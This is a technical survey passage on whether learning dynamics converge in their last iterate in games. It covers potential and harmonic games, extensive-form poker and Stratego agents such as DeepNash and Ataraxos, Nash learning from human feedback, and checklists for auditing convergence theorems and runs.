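*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025) considers finite games with an isolated equilibrium that uses all actions. Under a mild regularity condition, it proves that for every such game, some uncoupled rule with extra memory converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. But the rule depends on the game, and the paper constructs pairs of games for which no single rule of this kind can be stable at the mixed equilibria of both.

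The problem is worse in the game where both players want to match. There the real part of 1/λ is -1 in the escaping direction, and the trend estimate itself becomes unstable when h is above 1. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that any higher-order gradient rule that reaches the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game must be internally unstable. The players match only half the time at that equilibrium, so reaching it does not justify the instability.

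Anagnostides and colleagues give a test for unconstrained two-player games in which the players maximize x'Ay and x'By, with A and B square and invertible. OGDA converges at a linear rate for small steps if all eigenvalues of A'B are real and negative. A positive eigenvalue makes a broad class of gradient methods unstable.

A nearly zero-sum game can fail this test. Let A = diag(1, 0.001) and B = diag(-1, 0.001). The players have opposite interests in the first direction and a tiny common interest in the second, so A'B has a positive eigenvalue, 10^-6. OGDA diverges, but at eta = 0.1 the deviation in the second direction takes about 7,000 rounds to double, so a shorter run would appear to converge.

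### Zero-sum games on a network

Zero-sum polymatrix games are monotone, so the uniform 1/√T rate for EG and OGDA applies to them. Anagnostides and colleagues add a guarantee that does not require everyone to use the same rule. It rests on a bound that many optimistic rules satisfy:

regret ≤ α + β·(sum of squared payoff changes) - γ·(sum of the player's own squared movements).

In these games the players' regrets add up to at least 0. Each player's movement changes the others' payoffs, so if γ is large enough compared with β, adding the bounds limits the total squared movement. Some round among the first T therefore has movement of order 1/√T, and if the regularizer is smooth, little movement means a small gap. Players reach an ε-equilibrium within order 1/ε² rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee that they stay there.

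The same argument covers two-player games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game. Suppose the row player in matching pennies wins or loses 3 instead of 1, while the column player's stakes remain 1. The game is then neither zero-sum nor monotone. But tripling a player's losses has the same effect as tripling its step size, so the players are still playing matching pennies, only with different step sizes.

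### Potential games

In a potential game, there is a single function Φ of the strategy profile such that whenever one player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Congestion games, in which drivers choose roads and each road slows down with traffic, are the standard example. A pure profile that maximizes Φ is an equilibrium, so every potential game has a pure equilibrium.

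Plain gradient steps are enough in potential games. By a theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues, the potential Φ rises in each round by at least a constant multiple of the squared distance the players move. Since Φ is bounded, one of the first O(1/ε²) rounds must have a gap of at most ε. For example, when both players want to match, Φ = (2p - 1)(2q - 1) and the theorem's step size is 1/4. From p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, GDA moves to (0.75, 0.7), then (0.85, 0.825), then (1, 1), while Φ rises from 0.08 to 0.2, 0.455 and 1.

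The players may use different regularizers, but the step size still matters. If one player starts at heads and the other at tails, and both move simultaneously with eta = 1.5, they switch sides in every round and never match, which would not happen if they took turns.

If players' gains from deviating differ by at most δ from those in a potential game, Φ keeps rising until the gap is of order √δ. Small modelling errors in a congestion game therefore do limited harm, unlike in the nearly zero-sum example above.

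In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, both players face the same payoff table. If they choose the first action with probabilities p and q, its payoff advantage over the second action is kq + m for one player and kp + m for the other, so kpq + m(p + q) is a potential. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) studies plain MWU in this class, and *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* credits Wang and colleagues with a 2026 proof that MWU's last iterate converges there.

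The limit can depend on tiny differences at the start. Suppose both players want to mismatch. If they start at p = q = 0.7, MWU with small steps keeps p and q equal, and both converge to one half, the mixed equilibrium. If they start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.69, the row player converges to heads and the column player to tails. Two identical programs with identical starts can therefore converge to an equilibrium that almost any disturbance would make them leave.

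### Harmonic games

In a potential game, players' incentives pull together. In a harmonic game, they balance at every profile. A game is harmonic if there are positive weights μ_i(j), one for each player i and action j, such that at every pure profile a

sum over i and j of μ_i(j)·(player i's loss at a - its loss after switching to j) = 0.

In matching pennies, all weights can be 1. If both coins show heads, the row player would reduce its loss by 2 by switching, and the column player would increase its loss by 2. These changes sum to zero, as they do at the other three profiles. A harmonic game has no strict equilibrium, because the sum at a strict equilibrium would be negative: some terms would be negative and none would be positive.

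All two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic. A zero-sum game with a strict equilibrium is not harmonic, and it can even be a potential game. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *No-regret learning in harmonic games* that harmonic games, rather than zero-sum games, are the opposite of potential games.

They build on a 2011 theorem by Candogan and colleagues that every finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part. The split is unique apart from changes that do not affect the equilibria. For example, suppose the row player loses 3(2p - 1)(2q - 1) and the column player wins (2p - 1)(2q - 1). With equal weights, the potential part is a game in which each player loses (2p - 1)(2q - 1), and the harmonic part is matching pennies with doubled stakes.

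This is the game with unequal stakes from above, which is harmonic if the column player's weights are three times the row player's. The potential part may therefore be a misleading sign that play could settle at a pure equilibrium, and the relative size of the two parts in an equal-weight split is an unreliable guide to how play will behave.

**The weighted equality.** Legacci and colleagues prove that a game is harmonic exactly when there are positive weights m_i, one per player, and an interior profile c such that

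m_1·F_1(z)'(z_1 - c_1) + ... + m_n·F_n(z)'(z_n - c_n) = 0 for every profile z.

Here F_i is player i's part of the game operator. The profile c is always an equilibrium. At every profile, the weighted gradient is perpendicular to the direction of c. Monotonicity is a condition on every pair of profiles, whereas this condition only involves pairs that include c, so harmonic games need not be monotone.

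Continuous-time FTRL therefore keeps a weighted divergence from c constant, and Legacci and colleagues prove that play is Poincaré recurrent. They also prove that, in discrete time, optimistic and extragradient FTRL converge to the set of equilibria from any starting point, with bounded regret for each player, but they do not give a convergence rate.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* supplied one in October 2026. As in the energy argument for OMWU, plain steps increase the divergence and optimistic steps reduce it. The KL divergence, or its counterpart for another regularizer, from the limit after t rounds is at most

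2κ·exp(-γ·eta²·t) times its starting value,

where κ is the largest weight m_i divided by the smallest, and γ depends on the game, the regularizer and the starting profile. The theorem covers entropy, Tsallis entropies and the log-barrier, and does not need a unique equilibrium.

It needs a regularity condition with two parts. Near every equilibrium that play can reach from its start, the players' incentives must grow at least in proportion to the distance from that equilibrium, and at least one reachable profile must not be an equilibrium. Polymatrix games always satisfy the first part. For these games, the paper also proves that plain FTRL moves away from interior equilibria geometrically for as long as play stays within any fixed divergence of them.

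### A three-player example

The paper's first example has three players with two actions each. Write r_i for 2p_i - 1, where p_i is player i's probability of its first action. With weights 3, 6 and 4, the losses are

r_1(6r_2 - 4r_3), r_2(4r_3 - 3r_1) and r_3(3r_1 - 6r_2).

The three losses, weighted by 3, 6 and 4 respectively, always sum to zero, although their unweighted sum is not constant and the game is not monotone. The equilibria form the line segment r = (t/3, t/6, t/4) for t between -3 and 3.

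Near equal probabilities, the nonzero eigenvalues are ±i√54, so play circles this segment. At eta = 0.05, plain MWU increases the weighted distance from the segment by about 6.5% per round. The extragradient version reduces it by about 6% per round, and OMWU eventually reduces it by about 8% per round.

The starting profile determines where on the segment play ends. The three bracketed terms in the losses add up to zero, so the sum of the players' log-odds, log(p_i/(1 - p_i)), never changes. Optimistic play that starts at p = (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) and uses small enough steps therefore converges to about (0.651, 0.575, 0.613).

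The theorem applies only to much smaller steps. Since κ = 2, η must be below 1/1,760 even if the other constants took their smallest possible values. At that step size, the extragradient version would need about 80,000 rounds to halve the distance near the centre.

A second example shows why the rate depends on the starting point. The first player loses r_1·r_2·r_3, the second wins the same amount, and the third loses r_1·r_2 whichever action it takes. The third player therefore never changes strategy, and the other two play matching pennies with stakes of r_3. If r_3 starts at 0.01, convergence near the equilibrium takes about 10,000 times as many rounds as with r_3 close to 1. If r_3 starts at 0, every profile the players can reach is an equilibrium, and the regularity condition excludes this case.

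### Cycles, chaos and correlated play

Shapley's game has no pure equilibrium for play to reach after it leaves the mixed one. If the players take turns choosing their best replies, they cycle through six profiles: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1). The row player wins in three and the column player in the other three. Shapley used such a game to show that players who choose best replies to the average of past play may never settle.

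If play visits the six profiles equally often, each player wins half the time. Always choosing the same action would win only a third of the time, so neither player has any regret. The frequencies therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over action profiles from which no player gains by committing to one action in advance. They are not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' actions are correlated.

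In a general game, vanishing regret guarantees only that the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Legacci and colleagues note that this set can include strategies that no sensible player would use. However, Anagnostides and colleagues observe that if all players have vanishing regret and their strategies converge, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium.

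Players can also earn more when play fails to converge. In the six-profile cycle they win a total of 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that under optimistic mirror descent with a suitable regularizer, either play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in some round, or the players' average total payoff exceeds a standard lower bound for no-regret play.

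Play can be much less regular than a cycle. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, prove that continuous-time MWU in two-player matrix games can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. They build a game in which play reproduces the chaotic Lorenz system even though regret vanishes. Therefore, no general theory can predict the long-run behaviour of MWU in all games, and low regret does not imply that play is predictable.

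### Classifying a small game

In a two-by-two game, each player has four losses, and the relevant number for each player is the sum of the two on the main diagonal minus the sum of the two off it. Except in exact ties, the signs of these two numbers determine the answer.

- **Same sign.** The game is a potential game, possibly after rescaling one player's losses, and plain rules with small steps settle.
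- **Opposite signs.** If some equilibrium uses every action, the game is harmonic and needs an optimistic or extragradient rule. Otherwise one player has an action that is always best, and plain rules settle.
- **A zero.** That player's best action does not depend on the other player, so plain rules settle here too.

Larger games take more work.

1. **Check every pure profile for a strict equilibrium.** Each one attracts nearby play under regularized rules with small steps. If there are several, the start decides which one play reaches, and play from elsewhere may still cycle.
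2. **Test for a potential.** Pick two players and two actions for each, and hold everyone else fixed. Go round the four resulting profiles, changing one player's action at a time, and add up the changes in the moving player's loss. The game has an exact potential if the total is zero for every such choice.
3. **Look for a hidden zero-sum game.** Search for positive multiples of the players' losses that add up to a constant, ignoring any part of a player's loss that its own action cannot affect. In a two-player or polymatrix game, step sizes in the same proportions then bring back the guarantees for zero-sum games.
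4. **Test for harmonic weights.** The definition gives one linear equation per pure profile, so a linear program can search for positive weights. A quick way to rule them out is to find a profile where some player would gain by switching and no switch by anyone would cause a loss. In Jordan's game, "all heads" is such a profile. In Shapley's game, (1,3) is one.
5. **If all of these fail, compute the eigenvalues at each interior equilibrium.** First subtract from each player's gradient its average over actions, and consider only changes that keep every player's probabilities summing to 1. If all the eigenvalues are imaginary and none is zero, EG and OGDA with small steps converge from nearby starts. If one has a negative real part, small steps lead away from that equilibrium along at least one direction.

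The last test is local, so passing it does not show whether play that starts far away will converge. A game that fails it may still have a strict equilibrium elsewhere, to which play converges from most starting points.

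## Large games and neural networks

The tests for small games need a full table of payoffs. Poker and Stratego have far too many strategies for such a table, and a program may need a neural network to store even one strategy. Many last-iterate guarantees still hold in games with long sequences of moves, but few hold when a neural network represents the strategy.

### Games with many moves

An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which players may not see everything that has happened. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as all deals that give them a king. A pure strategy specifies an action at every information set, so ten information sets with two actions each allow 1,024 pure strategies.

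The sequence form avoids listing a player's pure strategies. It gives each action a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of the player's own choices up to and including that action. If a player bets with probability 0.6 and then calls a raise with probability 0.5, the weights are 0.6 for betting and 0.3 for calling. The weights for calling and folding must add up to 0.6, the weight for betting. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each needs only 20 weights. If x and y are the two players' weight vectors, the expected loss is x'Gy for a fixed matrix G, so it is linear in each player's weights.

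All the constraints on the weights are linear, so the strategy set, called a treeplex, is still a polytope. Popov's proof and the uniform 1/√T rate therefore apply to OGDA, with L equal to the largest singular value of G. Because the set is a polytope, OGDA also converges linearly, at a rate that depends on the game.

Projecting onto a whole treeplex is slow. A dilated regularizer makes the update faster by letting a player update one information set at a time. It applies an ordinary regularizer at each information set and scales it by the weight of the action that leads there. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, analyse updates with and without dilated regularizers.

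| Rule | Last-iterate result | Needs a unique equilibrium for this result | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGDA | Linear rate | No | Projection onto the whole treeplex |
| Dilated OGDA | Convergence without a rate | No | Projection at each information set |
| OMWU | Squared distance of order 1/t | Yes | Numerical optimization |
| Dilated OMWU | Linear rate | Yes | Explicit formula |

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for poker, runs regret matching at every information set. Its average iterate converges, but Lee and colleagues prove that its last iterate can diverge even in rock-paper-scissors.

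Experiments compared the last iterates of the optimistic rules with the average iterate of CFR+, a faster version of CFR. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and in a pursuit-evasion game, the optimistic rules had much smaller gaps than CFR+ after 1,000 rounds, and their gaps fell along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic plot. In Leduc poker, CFR+ was best after 5,000 rounds, partly because it updated the players in turn, while the optimistic rules updated both at once. Dilated OGDA beat CFR+ when CFR+ also updated both players at once.

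The linear-rate theorems do not cover the step sizes used in these experiments. In Kuhn poker, the theorems allow a step size of about 0.005, while the tuned step size for OGDA was 2. In Leduc poker, improvement with the permitted step sizes took too many rounds to observe.

### Games with states

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine the immediate loss and the next state. Each state has its own matrix game, in which each entry is the immediate loss plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. These values depend on how the players act in other states, so the matrix changes as they learn. Unlike in a single matrix game, the total loss is not convex in a player's policy, so low regret does not guarantee that the average policy converges to equilibrium.

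Suppose matching coins at one state leads to a second state, while a mismatch ends the game. If play at the second state follows the four-round cycle from the first section, the value of that state alternates between 0.36 and -0.36. The row player at the first state should then avoid a match in one round and seek one in the next. OGDA diverges under this kind of alternation.

In a separate paper on Markov games, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) solve this problem by running OGDA at every state while changing the estimated values more and more slowly:

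V_t(s) = (1 - alpha_t)·V_(t-1)(s) + alpha_t·(current expected loss at s),

with alpha_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) and H = 2/(1 - γ). At γ = 0.9, a new observation has a weight of 1 in the first round but only 2% by round 1,000. The swings in the example would then move the estimate by less than 0.01 per round.

With exact gradients, the squared distance from equilibrium falls like 1/T, but for 10 states and γ = 0.9, the theorem permits a step size of at most 10^-7. Even if the game-dependent constant is 1, the bound is about 10^34/T. The theorem therefore proves convergence, but its bound is too large to be used to predict how long a run will take.

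Under bandit feedback, the players also have to estimate the values from the states they visit. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a gap of order t^(-1/4), up to logarithms, in every round with high probability. The best earlier guarantee of this kind was slightly slower than t^(-1/9). Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller now takes 10,000 times as many rounds, down from more than a billion times as many.

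The method combines log-barrier updates with two value estimates. One quickly tracks the observed payoffs. The other defines the matrix games and changes only by small amounts, and only after the players have visited every state. The regularization also weakens more slowly while the two estimates differ.

The guarantee requires the expected time to reach any state from any other to stay below a fixed number, whatever policies the players use. This rules out games in which a player can avoid some state forever. Stratego violates the assumption within a single game because captured pieces never return. Even where the assumption holds, the guaranteed rate is slow. With 10 actions per player, γ = 0.9 and expected travel times between states of up to 100 rounds, the bound on the gap falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, after about 10^16 rounds, ignoring logarithms and hidden constants.

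### What changes with a neural network

Training a neural network changes the weights from which it computes action probabilities, and the loss may not be convex in those weights even when the problem is trivial. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, shows heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(-ab)), and heads always wins 1 while tails always loses 1. The weights (2, 2) and (-2, -2) both give heads a probability of 98%, for an expected loss of -0.96. Their average, (0, 0), gives heads a probability of 50%, for an expected loss of 0. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex in the weights.

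Three other things change as well.

- **Gradients come from sampled games.** They are noisy, and each game shows only the consequences of the moves that the players made.
- **Positions share weights.** An update that improves play in one position can make it worse in another.
- **Projection is impractical.** A network usually produces probabilities through a softmax, which exponentiates its outputs and rescales them to sum to 1. This makes its updates more like multiplicative weights than projected gradients.

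OGDA's advantages over OMWU on the simplex are therefore hard to use. Regularization is easier to add, because it only needs an extra term in the loss.

Exact averaging is impractical for the reasons given in the first section, but averaging recent weights is easy. These weights are usually close together, so averaging them avoids the problem in the example. DeepNash and Ataraxos, the two main programs for Stratego, both keep such an average, so the strategy they play is not strictly the last iterate.

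### DeepNash and a moving reference

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained the agent DeepNash entirely by self-play and used no search during games.

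Its learning rule, Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), uses the moving reference described earlier. Whenever a player makes a move, the program subtracts

0.2·log(current probability/reference probability)

from that player's reward and adds the same amount to the opponent's, so the game remains zero-sum. Making a move with twice its reference probability costs 0.14, where winning the game is worth 1.

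DeepNash kept each reference for 10,000 updates at first, then for 100,000 and finally for 35,000. It blended in each new reference gradually to avoid a sudden change in rewards. Training took 7.2 million updates and used about 5.5 billion games.

Softmax gives every move a positive probability, so the program occasionally made serious mistakes that a patient opponent could wait for. A final stage of training therefore removed moves with probabilities below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32.

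DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place there. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that these opponents were weaker than the ranking suggests, because most strong players had left the site. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy that they could try to exploit. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

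Perolat and colleagues describe the result as convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theory supports convergence in the matrix-game version. But nobody can compute a best response in full Stratego, so the evidence for the full game shows only playing strength.

### Ataraxos and a fading pull

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

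Ataraxos keeps its reference fixed and weakens the pull, while DeepNash does the reverse. The reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The loss for choosing moves has three parts:

policy loss = -(clipped gain) + 0.1·KL(new, current) + alpha·KL(new, reference).

The first term raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the network predicted, but caps how much one update can gain from the change. The second keeps the new policy close to the one used to play the games. The third pulls the policy towards the reference, with alpha = 0.05/n^0.3 in training iteration n.

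Over about 42,000 iterations, alpha fell from 0.05 to 0.002, a factor of 25, and the learning rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.000005, a factor of 20. This follows the theory, in which a weaker pull requires smaller steps, although no theorem covers this schedule for a neural network.

When the regularization pull faded too quickly, play improved rapidly at first, but the policy then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. When the pull faded too slowly, the program remained weak. In tests with three random seeds, removing the schedule for either the pull or the learning rate substantially changed performance. These tests concern how the pull fades, so they do not measure how well the program would learn without it.

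Sokota and colleagues also played 22 saved versions of the program against each other, and later versions generally beat earlier ones. If training had cycled, late versions would tend to lose to some early ones. But a program that steadily improves against earlier versions of itself may still be easy for a new opponent to exploit.

**What search added.** Before each move, Ataraxos uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It plays out about 1,000 short continuations, estimates a value q for each legal move, and then chooses a move with probability proportional to

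(exp(q)·reference^0.002·network^0.02)^(1/0.022).

This is a single step of magnetic mirror descent, the regularized rule described earlier, applied only to the current position. The table gives the playing strength of different versions on the Elo scale.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the pull towards the reference | 2,174 |
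| Search that ignores the opponent's play when guessing pieces | 2,148 |
| Search without the pull towards the network | 1,733 |

Search adds 123 Elo points, or an expected score of about 67% against the network alone by the usual Elo formula. Sokota and colleagues warn that such conversions are imprecise in a game with so much randomness.

Regularization matters within the search too. Suppose the network and the reference each give two moves equal probability, and search estimates that one is better by 0.02 on a scale from -1 to 1. The formula chooses that move about 71% of the time. Without regularization towards the network, it favours that move by about 22,000 to 1, so a small estimation error can decide the game. That version is 362 points weaker than no search.

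In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, games against humans separate the effect of search from that of training. Without search, the network won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It scored 55% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half a win. With search, it scored 67% against him in a second series, although he already knew its style. In full Stratego, all 20 games against Niemeijer used search, so they don't separate the two effects.

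Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 in computing, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The two programs also had different networks, simulators and methods of selecting training data, so this comparison does not show that a fading pull is better than a moving reference. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match, but DeepNash's code no longer works.

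### Comparing methods by exploitability

Playing programs against each other is an unreliable way to rank learning rules, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Exploitability avoids this problem by measuring how well the best possible opponent would do against a given program. It is usually defined as half the duality gap.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) computed exploitability exactly for five games with millions of information sets: Liar's Dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and two of Hex with hidden moves. It compared seven methods across 350 settings and about 7,000 training runs.

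Three of the seven methods compared were policy-gradient methods, which directly increase the probability of moves that did well. They included magnetic mirror descent and PPO, a standard method for training a single agent. The other four were R-NaD and three methods based on best responses or regret minimization. None of these four outperformed the policy-gradient methods.

This does not mean that plain self-play is safe, because PPO usually includes a bonus for randomness and a limit on the size of each update, the same main components as magnetic mirror descent. The earlier experiments that motivated the comparison used a stronger bonus than is common for single agents, and Rudolph and colleagues suggest that poor tuning may explain why PPO did badly in previous studies. Four of the group also worked on Ataraxos, but the group published the code and every run, so others can check the comparison.

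A well-tuned policy-gradient method with regularization is therefore a sensible starting point for a game of this size. Full Stratego is much larger, and the methods could rank differently there.

### Training language models on preferences

People's preferences between responses can form a cycle. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Giving each response a single score can't represent these preferences, although many training methods assume that such scores exist.

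*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this assumption by using the preference game from the first section, in which two models compete. The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. At equilibrium, no other model wins more than half its comparisons against the equilibrium model. In the example, the equilibrium model gives A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

Most methods also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its starting version. With a penalty strength of beta = 0.1 and a reference that gives each response equally often, the equilibrium in the example shifts to about 39% A, 17% B and 44% C. A model that always gave C would win 52.1% of comparisons against this equilibrium, so the penalty makes the model only slightly easier to beat here. The penalty can also help preserve fluent language, which the example leaves out.

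Since developers normally deploy the final model, the guarantee has to cover the last iterate. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, therefore combine the penalty with an extragradient step. If θ contains the model's scores for the responses before the softmax, the trial step is

θ_trial = (1 - eta·beta)·θ + eta·beta·θ_ref + eta·(win rates against the current model).

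The real step starts from the same θ but uses win rates against the trial model. The table compares the theoretical guarantees that Zhou and colleagues list, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main idea | Iterate covered | Error in the penalized game | Updates for a gap of ε without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, 2023 | Play against a mixture of the current and initial models | Last | Order 1/T | No result |
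| SPPO, 2024 | Multiplicative weights | Average | No result | Order 1/ε² |
| MPO, 2024 | Magnetic mirror descent | Last | Linear rate | Converges, no rate |
| ONPO, 2025 | Optimistic mirror descent | Average | No result | Order 1/ε |
| EGPO, 2025 | Extragradient with a penalty | Last | Linear rate | Order 1/ε |

Noise in the estimated win rates adds an error term of order σ²/(eta·beta²) to EGPO's bound, where σ² measures the size of the noise. Halving beta brings the penalized equilibrium closer to the original one but quadruples this term. A very small penalty therefore makes sense only with accurate preference data.

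These guarantees assume a separate adjustable score for every response, but a language model shares its weights across all responses. Several earlier methods also require developers to solve a smaller optimization problem at each update. In practice, developers take only a few gradient steps on this problem, and the errors can build up. EGPO instead takes gradient steps directly on a standard type of preference loss. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it had higher win rates than the baselines after the same number of passes through the data.

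Chen, Zhou and colleagues obtain a linear rate without a penalty, but they require that some equilibrium give every response positive probability. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, since most possible strings of text are nonsense.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the shared weights more directly. It proves last-iterate convergence with high probability for a self-play policy-gradient method with parametrized policies, but the analysis suggests that the method may become unstable. The paper therefore places the self-play updates inside a proximal point method, whose outer steps approach equilibrium gradually, and proves that this version converges too. It also tests a simpler variant, Nash Prox, on language models. As with EGPO, these tests include only a limited set of rivals, so a model could beat them all and still lose to an untested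 response strategy.

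## Checking a claim of convergence or a run

A true claim about convergence may not cover the case a user cares about. For example, it may concern a different iterate or hold only in the final round. The full conditions are usually in the theorem rather than the abstract.

### Questions for a theorem

1. **Which iterate?** The last, average, best and random iterates can behave very differently. Optimistic rules also keep two profiles, so check whether the theorem covers the one the players play or the one in memory.
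2. **Which measure?** A bound on the KL divergence bounds the gap only through its square root. A uniform bound on the gap gives no uniform bound on the distance.
3. **Uniform or instance-dependent?** Look for constants that depend on the equilibrium or on the particular payoffs, including in the limit on the step size.
4. **Which games, and the equilibrium of which game?** The theorem may require a unique equilibrium, one that uses every action, or a game without constraints. It may also concern a penalized game, whose equilibrium is somewhere else.
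5. **Which feedback?** Players may see exact gradients, noisy gradients, the exact value of a mixed strategy, or only the loss of one sampled action.
6. **Every round, or one chosen in advance?** Check too whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability.
7. **Is the learning uncoupled?** Some methods need a shared random number, or a step size that depends on the other players' payoffs.

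### Four published claims

In *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) claimed a gap of order 1/t, up to logarithms, in every round t. Their method runs optimistic updates on a penalized game in stages, halving the penalty and restarting "from scratch" after each stage. In 2025, Cai and colleagues reported a flaw in the proof that leaves the rate valid only in some rounds.

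They do not say where the proof breaks, but the restarts are a likely cause. Suppose the game is matching pennies, except that the row player loses 10 when both coins show tails, and all payoffs are divided by 10. If both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, the duality gap is 0.45. If every stage begins from those strategies, the gap returns to 0.45 at each restart, even late in the run. Recovery can also be slow. With two actions per player, the theorem allows a step size of at most 1/32. At a penalty strength of 0.01, it guarantees only that the divergence from the penalized equilibrium halves about every 2,200 rounds.

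This matters to players who bear the loss of every round, but not to a program that stops at the end of a stage. Cai and colleagues did not repair the proof, but their own running-average method has a 1/T rate in every round for matrix and polymatrix games. Anchored OGDA also has a 1/T rate in every round for two-player zero-sum extensive-form games, if players can project onto the whole treeplex.

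In their 2025 paper on bandit feedback, Fiegel and colleagues also had to deal with restarts, because their regularized method has its best guarantee only near a final round chosen in advance. To cover every round, they run a new copy of the method alongside the old one and shift play to it gradually, so the gap does not jump. In the tenth stage, which lasts 327,680 rounds, the new copy at first plays about one round in 330,000 and takes over completely after about 104,000 rounds.

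But both players must switch between copies in the same rounds, which they arrange with a shared random number. The paper's exploration method also needs a shared random number. The same five researchers removed both conditions in 2026 with their log-barrier method.

The same result can have different convergence rates in different measures. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) state a rate of T^(-1/4) for monotone games. Fiegel and colleagues read this as a rate for the KL divergence, which gives a rate of only T^(-1/8) for the gap.

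Even that reading overstates the result for matrix games. The theorem bounds a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance built from a convex function p, and requires each player's loss to stay convex after subtracting a multiple of p. Dong and colleagues say that no suitable p exists when losses are linear, as they are in a matrix game. The choice of p can also make the bound trivial. One of their examples uses p(x) = x, for which the divergence between any two points is zero.

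For linear losses they have a separate theorem, with a rate of T^(-1/6) for a final round fixed in advance. It bounds the expected value of F(z)'(z - z*), which compares the profile z with the equilibrium z* instead of with the best deviations. In a two-player zero-sum game this equals

x'Ay* - x*'Ay.

In matching pennies both terms are zero at every profile, so the bound holds even for play that cycles forever with a gap of 1.2.

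Reading the theorems can also reveal that a result is weaker than the paper's summary claims. The August 2024 version's list of contributions gives each player's regret in monotone games as order T^(1/4), but the theorem proves only T^(3/4), up to a logarithm.

In 2017, Semenov extended Popov's convergence proof from projected steps to general regularizers. Orabona explains that the extension works only if the regularizer is differentiable on the whole strategy set, and entropy is not differentiable at the boundary.

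The extended argument requires the regularizer's gradient to stop changing as play slows down. For entropy, that gradient contains log x(i), which can keep changing when the probability x(i) is tiny and hardly moves.

Orabona pointed out the error in 2019, and he thinks a proof that Mertikopoulos and colleagues published that year seems to have the same problem. In 2024, Cai and colleagues still cited that paper as showing that OMWU converges without a unique equilibrium, so a citation is weak evidence that anyone has checked the proof. Orabona's 2026 proof settles whether OMWU converges in that case.

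### Testing a run of a small game

In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, the gap takes only two matrix-vector products:

gap = largest entry of A'x - smallest entry of Ay.

With more players, add up what each could gain by switching to its best action.

1. **Compute the gap of the profile played.** If there are too many rounds to plot, divide the run into blocks and plot the largest gap in each. Plotting every thousandth round can miss the peaks.
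2. **Use a logarithmic scale for the gap.** A linear rate then appears as a straight line. If the round number is on a logarithmic scale too, a rate of 1/√T appears as a line with slope -1/2.
3. **Plot each player's smallest probability, also on a logarithmic scale.** This shows whether play is approaching the boundary.
4. **Solve the game by linear programming and plot the distance from the solution.** In the near-tie game with δ = 0.01, OMWU has a gap of only 0.005 at round 2,700. But the KL divergence from equilibrium is still about 0.62, compared with 0.64 at the start, so play has made almost no progress. If the game has many equilibria, use the distance to the nearest one.
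5. **Repeat with half the step size and twice as many rounds.** A rule with a smaller step needs more rounds to cover the same ground.
6. **Repeat from another start, preferably a random one.** In rock-paper-scissors, equal probabilities are already the equilibrium, so even plain GDA appears to converge from there.

The table lists common failures.

| Failure | Gap | Smallest probability | With half the step size | Usual cause |
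|---|---|---|---|---|
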